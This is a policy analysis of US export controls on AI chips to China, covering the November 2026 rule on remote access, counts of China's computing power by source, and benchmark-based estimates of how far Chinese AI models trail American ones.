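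Congress has considered a more direct fix, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control access to chips over a network as it controls shipments. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate hasn't, and its supporters did not include it among the chip measures they attached to this year's defence bill. In December Nanos and colleagues still listed it as forthcoming legislation.

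### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule in mid-November, and it took effect on November 19, 2026, without the usual public comment period. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

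The "super intelligence" chips in the text are artificial intelligence chips, not a new kind of chip. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) explains that an executive order now directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

The main provision still doesn't treat renting as an export, but it requires a licence for some of the chips used to provide rented computing power. A company needs one to export advanced chips, send them on to another country, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking who will use the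 chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 per H100 ≈ 760 H100s

The threshold of 760 H100s is equivalent to only about 300 B200s, counting each B200 as 2.5 H100s, and those would draw well under a megawatt. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for about two months to train V3. With 760, the same run would have taken a little over five months, so the threshold is low enough to slow serious training but not to prevent it.

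The threshold also applies across "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, including over digital links. Without this provision, a cloud company could serve a large Chinese customer from ten buildings, each just below the limit. The definition might cover a big provider's whole network, and Morrison Foerster suggests that these providers consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

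Two further details make the control hard to avoid. It still applies after the original sale, so a Malaysian operator that bought chips for local customers, even second-hand, needs a licence before it switches them to ByteDance. It also has no exemption for foreign-made equipment with a small share of American content. A similar exemption helped foreign suppliers keep selling to Huawei in 2019.

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement, but not from the data centre control. Oracle could install chips in Johor for American customers without a licence, but it would need one to make large numbers of them available to ByteDance.

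The examples below show how the parts fit together:

| Example | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An exporter ships H100s to ByteDance's own office in Singapore | Yes, since 2023 |
| A Malaysian company imports 10,000 H100s for Malaysian customers | Yes, under the new country requirement |
| An American company installs 10,000 H100s in Malaysia for American customers | No, if the exporter meets the reporting conditions |
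| The same company installs them for ByteDance | Yes, under the data centre control |
| A Japanese company installs 15,000 B200s for Tencent | Yes, under the data centre control |
| A Japanese company installs 500 H100s for Tencent and has no other Chinese customers | No |
| An American company installs 10,000 H100s in Texas for ByteDance | No |

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips would be serious for an operator that plans to grow, but less so for one whose building is already full, though even that operator will need replacement parts. The scope of this provision is uncertain, partly because the rule has an exception for "commercial recommender" systems. This presumably means software that chooses videos or products for users, in which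 case the exception could be valuable to the owner of TikTok.

BIS also made statements about the legal status of older data centres with Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls those statements contestable. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has good reason to object if BIS now suggests that the operator was breaking the rules. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, but it applies in the meantime.

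### The first weeks

Suppliers reacted well before the deadline. Besides Nvidia's reported halt to server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. They also cite reports that some operators with Chinese tenants are looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused lending to such projects.

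If these reports are right, the rule is having effects well beyond its legal requirements. It only requires a licence, and BIS could still approve many of these shipments. But a bank that lends against a seven-year contract with a Chinese tenant can't yet know whether BIS will allow the tenant to stay.

Investors in Malaysia were worried too, and shares in MN Holdings, a company in the data centre business there, fell by as much as 19% on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The next day the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centre operators should comply with the American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and those data centres are worth little without chips.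 The Dutch government has objected far more openly to American plans for ASML than Malaysia has to these restrictions.

Beijing could respond by letting in the roughly 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong, if Nvidia were willing to resume sales. Their combined computing power equals more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all rented computing, so they would replace much of what was lost. Beijing was able to limit H200 imports to small numbers for most of 2026 partly because Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. Letting in more would undercut its policy of pushing companies towards Huawei.

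### What remains open

The largest gap is in the United States. The new control applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries, so it doesn't cover a chip that an American company installs in Texas. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule is therefore more lenient towards a cluster in Texas than towards the same cluster in Japan, although both give the Chinese customer the same computing power. This is partly defensible because American officials can inspect a site in Texas far more easily than one in Johor. But they would first need to know who was using it, and the cloud companies haven't readily shared that information. The Remote Access Security Act would be the more natural way to deal with this gap.

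Small rentals also remain legal, which leaves a modest gap in the rule. A Chinese company could rent up to 760 H100s in each of several data centres, provided that the sites were not linked and had no other large Chinese customers. It would need about 1,350 such sites to replace all the capacity in ChinaTalk's median estimate. Scattered sites would be nearly useless for training one large model, which needs fast connections among all its chips, but they would work well for answering users' questions.

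A harder problem is identifying the customer. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" Chinese companies, so it still applies when they rent through a front company. But the operator has to work out who ultimately owns the tenant, and the Megaspeed case shows how long that can take even for federal investigators. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule requires data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. Those companies have an incentive not to look closely, because they will lose the customer if they find a Chinese owner.

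### A switch or a supply

There was a reasonable case for letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Washington permanently loses control of a chip in Shenzhen, whereas a chip in Johor belongs to a company that needs American suppliers and usually wants to stay on good terms with the US government. If Chinese developers came to depend on rented chips, Washington could cut off their access in a crisis. The developers would also have less reason to put up with Huawei's software.

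Critics of remote access objected that it could be cut off but had not been, so Chinese companies were using the most advanced chips in the world. ChinaTalk argues that this access made the controls on those chips practically useless. There was no limit on how much each customer could rent, and the chips were not cut-down versions like the H20.

The events of November 2026 give some support to the first argument. Washington did order a cutoff, and new supplies reportedly stopped within weeks, much faster than any control on chipmaking equipment has worked. The more important test will come after February 17, when it should become clearer whether the cutoff also works for chips that Chinese companies were already using.

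But cutting off access to the chips can't recover what they have already produced. A model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V3, takes up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry that from Johor to China in nine minutes. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a control on the parameters of some advanced models, and the November rule repealed it. The leverage from renting was therefore most valuable early on, and the United States let renting continue for four years after the first AI chip controls.

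The new rule is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the year's policy. Between December 2025 and May 2026 BIS approved the sale of 879,000 chips to companies in China, where Washington could never switch them off. Six months later BIS began requiring a licence before a data centre in Japan could let a Chinese company use more than 760 H100s. The rented chips were often better than the H200, which is a reason to restrict them, but anyone who valued the ability to switch chips off should have been more worried about the sales.

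## China's computing power counted by source

Chinese companies have obtained AI computing power from four sources: American chips bought legally, smuggled chips, Chinese chips, and foreign chips rented abroad. In April 2026 ChinaTalk added these up and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly a seventh of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
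|---|---|---|---|
| Bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 16% |
| Chinese chip firms | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents from Chinese firms. Nine smaller makers, led by Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, supplied the rest. They sold about 1.2 million chips, but each has on average only a sixth of an H100's computing power.

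The low and high ends of the total's range equal the sums of the four estimates' low and high ends. If the errors in those estimates are unrelated, all four are unlikely to be far too low or far too high at once, so the true range is narrower, perhaps 2.2 to 4 million. The count also includes chips that have since broken down, and some of the A100s are now six years old.

### A second estimate from demand

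Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, instead derived the total from an estimate of how much work China's AI systems do, and also got 2.8 million. The two analysts didn't compare numbers until both had finished.

Corvino first estimates that running models for users would take 237,000 H100s working around the clock. Businesses that build AI models into their own software account for the most, about 50,000. Recommendation systems take 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial uses take 45,000, the figure Corvino is least confident in. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000. Chips that serve users are partly idle at night and between requests, so Corvino assumes they work 55% of the time, which raises the number required to 431,000.

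Corvino measures the computing power needed for training in chip-hours. DeepSeek disclosed 2.8 million for its V3 model, and Corvino raises this by half because he or she suspects that Chinese developers understate their use. Adding the other companies and their experiments brings the total to 298 million hours a year. A chip used for training four months a year at 80% provides 2,336 hours, so by Corvino's estimate China needs about 128,000 of them.

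That makes 558,000 in all. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of the chips China owns are working at any moment, because many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The 20% figure comes from conversations and other people's guesses. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million, so the method could produce almost any plausible total.

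The last step also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at night or between training runs. On average, 237,000 chips are serving users and about 34,000 are training models at any moment. Dividing that total by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half of the supply-side count. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore very weak evidence, even though the analysts worked separately.

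A Chinese government speech may provide a better check. According to the speech, China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that figure is for 16-bit numbers, as Chinese official figures usually are, it equals the computing power of 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's count is 1.8 million without the rented chips. Officials may have missed smuggled chips or included older ones that ChinaTalk left out, but their figure comes from a separate source.

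### The total in 2026

By October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated China's total computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Rented chips made up about 1 million of the 4.6 million, the same as in ChinaTalk's count, so all of the increase over that count was inside China.

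About 1.8 million H100-equivalents is a lot to add in less than a year. Huawei's expected output for all of 2026 is roughly 860,000, and Nvidia's licensed H200 sales add fewer than 100,000. The servers that Nanos and colleagues traced through Malaysia and Indonesia could account for as many as 550,000. The remaining 300,000 or so would have to come from smaller Chinese makers and anything ChinaTalk missed. The 4.6 million figure is plausible only if smuggling continued on a large scale or the earlier count was too low.

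The Institute for Progress's forecast for 2027 included 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents. That figure now looks much too high, because BIS restricted such rentals a few weeks after the forecast.

### Where the Ascends really came from

A chip's brand doesn't reliably show who made it. ChinaTalk's count includes 600,000 Huawei Ascend 910Bs, with one logic die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two each, for a total of 1.9 million dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made 2.9 million dies for Huawei through Sophgo. Even if a fifth of packages failed, enough dies would remain for every Ascend in the count.

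But SMIC was also making dies, and Huawei kept some of its TSMC dies for 2026. If Huawei uses TSMC dies in all 430,000 of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects it to make that year, it would need about 1.1 million, leaving enough for 77% of the earlier chips. Three quarters is therefore a reasonable assumption for the TSMC share. Using the lower estimate of 2 million TSMC dies, the share would be only about 40%.

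Chinese brands account for 32% of China's computing power, but the share is much smaller if chips with foreign parts are excluded. Without the Ascends that have TSMC dies, it is 13%. Without the remaining Ascends, which have SMIC dies but Korean memory, it is 7%. That 7% comes from the nine smaller makers, and some of their chips probably contain foreign dies or memory too. Almost none of the total is Chinese from start to finish, because SMIC prints its dies on Dutch machines.

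The domestic share is rising now that Huawei can get some Chinese memory. About 990,000 of the Ascends in Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026 probably use it, and each has about half the computing power of an H100. They would bring the total for domestically made chips to around 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 15% of the 4.6 million.

### Leaked, held, allied-sourced or permitted

The table below counts each chip once, grouped by how the buyer got it. The last column replaces ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as the American AI company xAI had at the time. This raises the total to 3.05 million.

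| Route | What it includes | H100-equivalents | Share | Share with 660,000 smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carve-out | Rented chips, and the A800, H800, H20 and MI308X | 1,426,000 | 50% | 47% |
| Leaked | Smuggled Nvidia chips, and Ascends with TSMC dies | 978,000 | 34% | 39% |
| Allied-sourced, not leaked | Ascends with SMIC dies and Korean memory | 175,000 | 6% | 6% |
| Held | A100s and MI250Xs from before October 2022 | 63,000 | 2% | 2% |
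| Other Chinese chips | The nine smaller makers | 204,000 | 7% | 7% |

In both versions, Chinese companies obtained about half of China's computing power in ways that US rules allowed at the time. Catching every smuggler would have removed only 16% to 22% of the total, and also stopping the Sophgo scheme would have raised that to between a third and two fifths. Better enforcement would have helped considerably, but the way BIS wrote the rules mattered more.

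That ranking is less certain than the percentages make it look. Leaked supply would exceed carve-outs if smugglers had delivered more than about 900,000 H100-equivalents, which is within Epoch AI's range of up to 1.6 million. It would also narrowly exceed them if Epoch AI's central figure is right and Chinese companies rented only the 670,000 that King considers likely.

The finding that China depends on American designs is much more robust. Lawful, smuggled and rented chips, nearly all from Nvidia, make up 68% of ChinaTalk's total, or 70% with the higher smuggling figure. Across Epoch AI's range of smuggling estimates, the share varies from 66% to 77%. The Institute for Progress expects it to be about 65% in 2027.

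Other chips besides the Ascends with TSMC dies fit more than one category. The H20s, for instance, became held supply when the US government began requiring a licence for them in April 2025, and the Korean memory in Ascends is often held supply too. Counting these chips in every category they fit would inflate the total from 2.8 million to about 4.5 million.

Allied-sourced supply looks small in the table partly because the table groups chips by seller, which is Nvidia in most categories. At least nine tenths of the computing power China uses comes from hardware containing dies made in Taiwan or memory made in Korea.

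### The gap with the United States

Subtracting ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China from the world total leaves about 17 million, six times what China had. Companies in Europe, Japan and the Gulf own part of that, so the US had somewhat less than six times China's computing power at the end of 2025.

The gap has probably widened since. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. At 2.5 H100s each, that is 17 million H100-equivalents, which would double the stock outside China. Even if China has 4.6 million, the ratio could then be as high as 7 to 1. For training alone, the Institute for Progress puts the American advantage at about 16 to 1, according to ServerNews. That ratio is probably higher because so many of China's chips are H20s.

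China is much further behind in production. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. The higher figure counts Nvidia's newest chips at their speed on 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory for AI chips as Huawei.

Two thirds of China's computing power comes from American chips, which is why China's position is much stronger when measured by the chips it owns or rents than by the chips it produces. The export controls allowed most of those American chips and failed to stop the rest.

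Ratios in H100-equivalents also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* imagines two countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest in a few large clusters. The other has about 7 million, mostly weak and scattered. Only the first can train the next generation of leading models, because the second country's chips have slower memory and spend more time exchanging data. Blackwell chips can also run roughly twice as fast by using 4-bit numbers, a gain that H100-equivalents don't count.

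ChinaTalk overstates the effect of slow links when it says they can stop a model from learning at all. In ordinary synchronised training, the chips wait for each other's results, so slow links make training slower and more expensive but don't corrupt the model. The delay can still be long enough to make a very large training run impractical.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Training one large model works best with all the chips at a single site, and the gap is wider when single sites are compared. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on its buildings, to work out how much heat the chips inside can give off and so how much power they can draw. They could tell which buildings were running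 from moving fans and what looked like water vapour.

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation, with computing power equal to 81,000 H100s (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

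According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since. Horinger reached 81,000 in August 2026, which puts the largest sites in China around two years behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will grow more slowly, to 104,000 by the end of December and 141,000 early in 2028.

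Chinese companies haven't had to rely on sites like Horinger, because they could rent clusters abroad. Horinger is therefore better evidence of what China can build at home with Huawei's chips than of the largest cluster a company like ByteDance could use.

### More electricity than chips

China's clear advantage is electricity. According to the Institute for Progress, it has several times the generating capacity of the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's boom in building power capacity could help it narrow the gap in AI. Huang went further, telling an interviewer that China can connect four or ten times as many weaker chips because its energy is free.

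The Horinger site uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Nvidia's B200 needs less than half as much power for the same arithmetic. China can tolerate this inefficiency because its power is cheap. Matching Colossus 2 with 910Cs would take about 2.4 gigawatts. China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity, compared with 56 in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

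But it would also take 1.5 million 910Cs, and Huawei had sold 907,000 in total by the end of March 2026. Even if all the AI chips in China used as much power as Horinger's, they would need less than a third of the country's data centre capacity. Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips affordable to run, but China doesn't have enough of them.

### Who gets the chips

The large internet companies have had the widest choice of chips, because they could buy some licensed H200s, rent Blackwells abroad and install Ascends at home. They also have data centre space, and the largest tenant leases about a fifth of China's data centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

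Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes start-ups' greater shortage of chips to their limited capital as well as the controls. Even Alibaba plans to invest only about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of the compute gap would therefore exist without export controls.

The best-known start-ups have nevertheless obtained Nvidia's newest chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined models with published parameters. Training starts from random numbers, which leave traces in the finished model. Each generation of chips produces these numbers slightly differently, so the traces can reveal which generation the developer used. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group match Blackwell,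 while earlier models from the same companies match the older Hopper generation.

This evidence is unusually direct, and the investigators reproduced two of the matches on real Blackwell chips. It shows which chips created the starting numbers, and the same chips probably did the training too. But it can't show where the chips were. That matters because a Blackwell in Shenzhen would almost certainly be smuggled, while a start-up could lawfully rent one in Malaysia until November 2026.

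Blablová and Rahman checked about 130 language models by Chinese developers from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% had been trained on Western hardware. Models increasingly run on Chinese chips, but the shift has been uneven. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Western hardware still produced most of DeepSeek's output.

Two recent reports suggest that Chinese chips are gaining ground. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia (Hart, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, 2026), half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. They would give a single start-up the computing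 power of about 80,000 H100s, roughly as much as Horinger has.

Much less is known about universities and state bodies. The contracts that C4ADS found cover only 56 restricted chips, and Corvino's figure for surveillance and military use is little more than a guess. Universities and government laboratories often can't set up a subsidiary in Singapore or sign a billion-dollar contract in Japan, so they probably depend on Chinese chips and small batches from resellers.

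Under the controls, a Chinese company's access to computing power therefore depends largely on its money and its reach abroad. A large company could train a model on Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia and run it on Huawei Ascend chips in China. This puts state laboratories at a disadvantage, as Washington intended, but the companies with the best access include some on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

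China has also wasted some of its chips. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes a temporary glut after many companies that had rushed to build large models in 2023 stopped training new ones. Chinese media wrote of "fake" clusters of 10,000 chips. ChinaTalk expected the glut to end in mid-2025. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that by September 2026 chips were so scarce that Huawei had shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide. If ByteDance and Tencent lose their rented chips in 2027, they will have to compete for Huawei's Ascend chips with start-ups, which cannot pay as much.

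## How far Chinese AI models lag

Since 2023, the best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months. That gap is surprisingly small for companies with a fraction of their American rivals' computing power. It has led many people to conclude that scarce chips hardly matter, an argument that began with DeepSeek.

### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. DeepSeek says training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. It estimated the cost at $5.6 million by pricing each chip-hour at $2, as if it had rented the chips.

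The $5.6 million figure covers one successful training run, and is roughly what that last step would cost someone who already knew how to do it. DeepSeek's technical report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, R1's extra training and the purchase of the chips. The 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost $57 million at $28,000 each, the typical price of an H100 in 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, about 24 times as many as it used for V3.

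Many investors took the training cost reported by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as the price of catching up with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

Some commentators concluded that the controls had failed, since DeepSeek had almost matched the best American models using chips designed to comply with the controls. Others replied that the controls had not yet taken effect, because BIS had allowed sales of the H800 until October 2023 and it was nearly as good as an H100 for most training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older and that its low cost fitted a long trend of falling costs. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, but the point about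 the H800 is correct. V3 was evidence against the 2022 threshold but provided little evidence about the rules that replaced it.

The second reading has a weakness. DeepSeek's later models show signs that the company used Blackwell chips, which BIS never allowed into China. Defenders of the controls can again blame a gap in the rules, this time smuggling or rented chips. If every Chinese success turns out to depend on some gap, the controls may be sound in principle, but as the US government enforced them, they did not stop Chinese companies from building good models.

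DeepSeek's staff have described chips as a constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its researchers wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading American models because they had used less computing power to train it. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness in a paper promoting the model.

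### Turning test scores into months

Researchers measure the lag by giving models the same tests and finding how long ago an American model first scored as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025. It combines many tests, or benchmarks, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives more credit for harder tests.

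The estimated lag depends on how researchers treat the time between releases, because scores jump when new models come out. DeepSeek's R1 scored about 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 137 the previous September, and its o1 had scored 143 in December. R1 was therefore four months behind if measured from o1-mini, the American model just below it, and one month behind if measured from o1, the one just above.

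The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, uses a similar method. It treats models as students and test questions as exam questions, and assumes that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(model's ability − question's difficulty))

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were only two months old, so the choice of tests changed the estimated lag by about six months.

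| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics, public) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, mostly private) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 78% | 44% |

Private tests deserve more weight because a developer can train a model for public ones, either deliberately or by accident when collecting text from the internet that includes the answers. But the private tests are also harder, and a test on which two models both score 96% is too easy to show which is better, even if neither was trained on the questions. The table can't show how much of the difference between public and private results comes from training and how much from difficulty.

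CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, so it has a stake in the results. But it committed to its tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials and executives had taken comfort in a lead of 6 to 12 months, and that Kimi K3 had "reset the AI race overnight".

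In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag on two indexes and got very different answers. The first, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives 58% of its weight to short programming problems and tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The second is the ECI, for which the analyst had to estimate K3's score from early results.

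| Chinese model | Measure | Closest American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, estimated | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

K3's results were unusually uneven. The Decoder reports that it came first in a test in which people choose between web pages built by different models. On the hardest problems of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, it got about 39%, while some American models got close to 90%. British and American government testers found a similar weakness in cybersecurity. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never took full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The testers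 had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen the full difference.

Several news reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. These percentages are a poor measure of how far behind Chinese models are in time, because a gap in scores shrinks automatically as both sides approach the maximum.

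Later that month, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best American model (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). A DeepSeek model also came second in a cybersecurity evaluation, so the weakness the government testers found in K3 may not apply to every Chinese developer.

In late 2026, Chinese models seem to lag American ones by four to eight months in general ability. This estimate comes from comparing Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models from August 2025 to March 2026. K3.1 Pro is probably better than K3, but American companies have also released stronger models since July. The lag is shorter in everyday programming, perhaps one or two months, and longer in advanced mathematics.

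All these figures compare released models. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and gave it to selected customers. K3 was well short of Mythos's estimated score in July, and the analyst scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos around March 2027, eleven months after its launch. American companies also tend to test models longer before release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true lag.

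### Why a tenfold gap can mean a few months

A model's training cost depends on how much arithmetic it needs as well as on the price of the chips. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

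Training DeepSeek's V3 would have taken 18 times as many operations if the model had used all its parameters for every token. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's original GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. An updated V3, released two years later, scored eleven points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and took about a sixth as many operations.

American companies can use the same methods, so efficiency doesn't by itself reduce the ratio between the two sides' computing power, but it does reduce the lag in months. The largest AI data centres have doubled in size about every seven months. If that were the only source of progress, a company with a tenth of the computing power would be 3.3 doublings, or 23 months, behind. But researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight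 months. Together, the two trends double a developer's effective computing power every 3.7 months, so the same company would be only about a year behind. This assumes that Chinese companies learn new methods as soon as American ones do, which is optimistic, but much of the research is public.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the gap in computing between some American and Chinese companies at about tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined. Chinese companies have invented some important methods, such as DeepSeek's way of compressing the data a model stores about a conversation. But the essay argues that they are unlikely to make up for the gap by inventing better methods faster, because testing new ideas takes many chips and American companies pay researchers more.

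Some evidence suggests that scarcity changed what Chinese researchers work on. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls China's research shifted towards compressing models, running them more cheaply and adapting them with less computing power. The controls may explain this shift, but it also came after ChatGPT's release, when developers everywhere began to worry about the cost of serving users.

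Chinese companies can also concentrate their chips on a few large training runs, so China's total computing power is a poor predictor of whether one company can train a good model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Running at the same rate as the chips that trained DeepSeek's V3, 10,000 H800s could do that in two weeks. That number of chips is less than 0.4% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted.

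The approach has limits. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took 16 times as much computation as training K2 Thinking, which would keep the same 10,000 chips busy for more than seven months. Final training runs also use less computing power than experiments do, and much less at MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that moves chips from experiments to one big run has fewer chances to learn what that run should include.

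### Learning from American models

A developer can improve a weaker model by sending a stronger one a large number of questions and training the weaker model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The developer still needs chips, but it avoids much of the trial and error that produced the answers.

DeepSeek distilled R1 by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on its answers. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94% on a mathematics test and 62% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 34% on the science test. Distillation can transfer skill in a narrow subject with little computing power, but small models can't hold all the knowledge in a large one.

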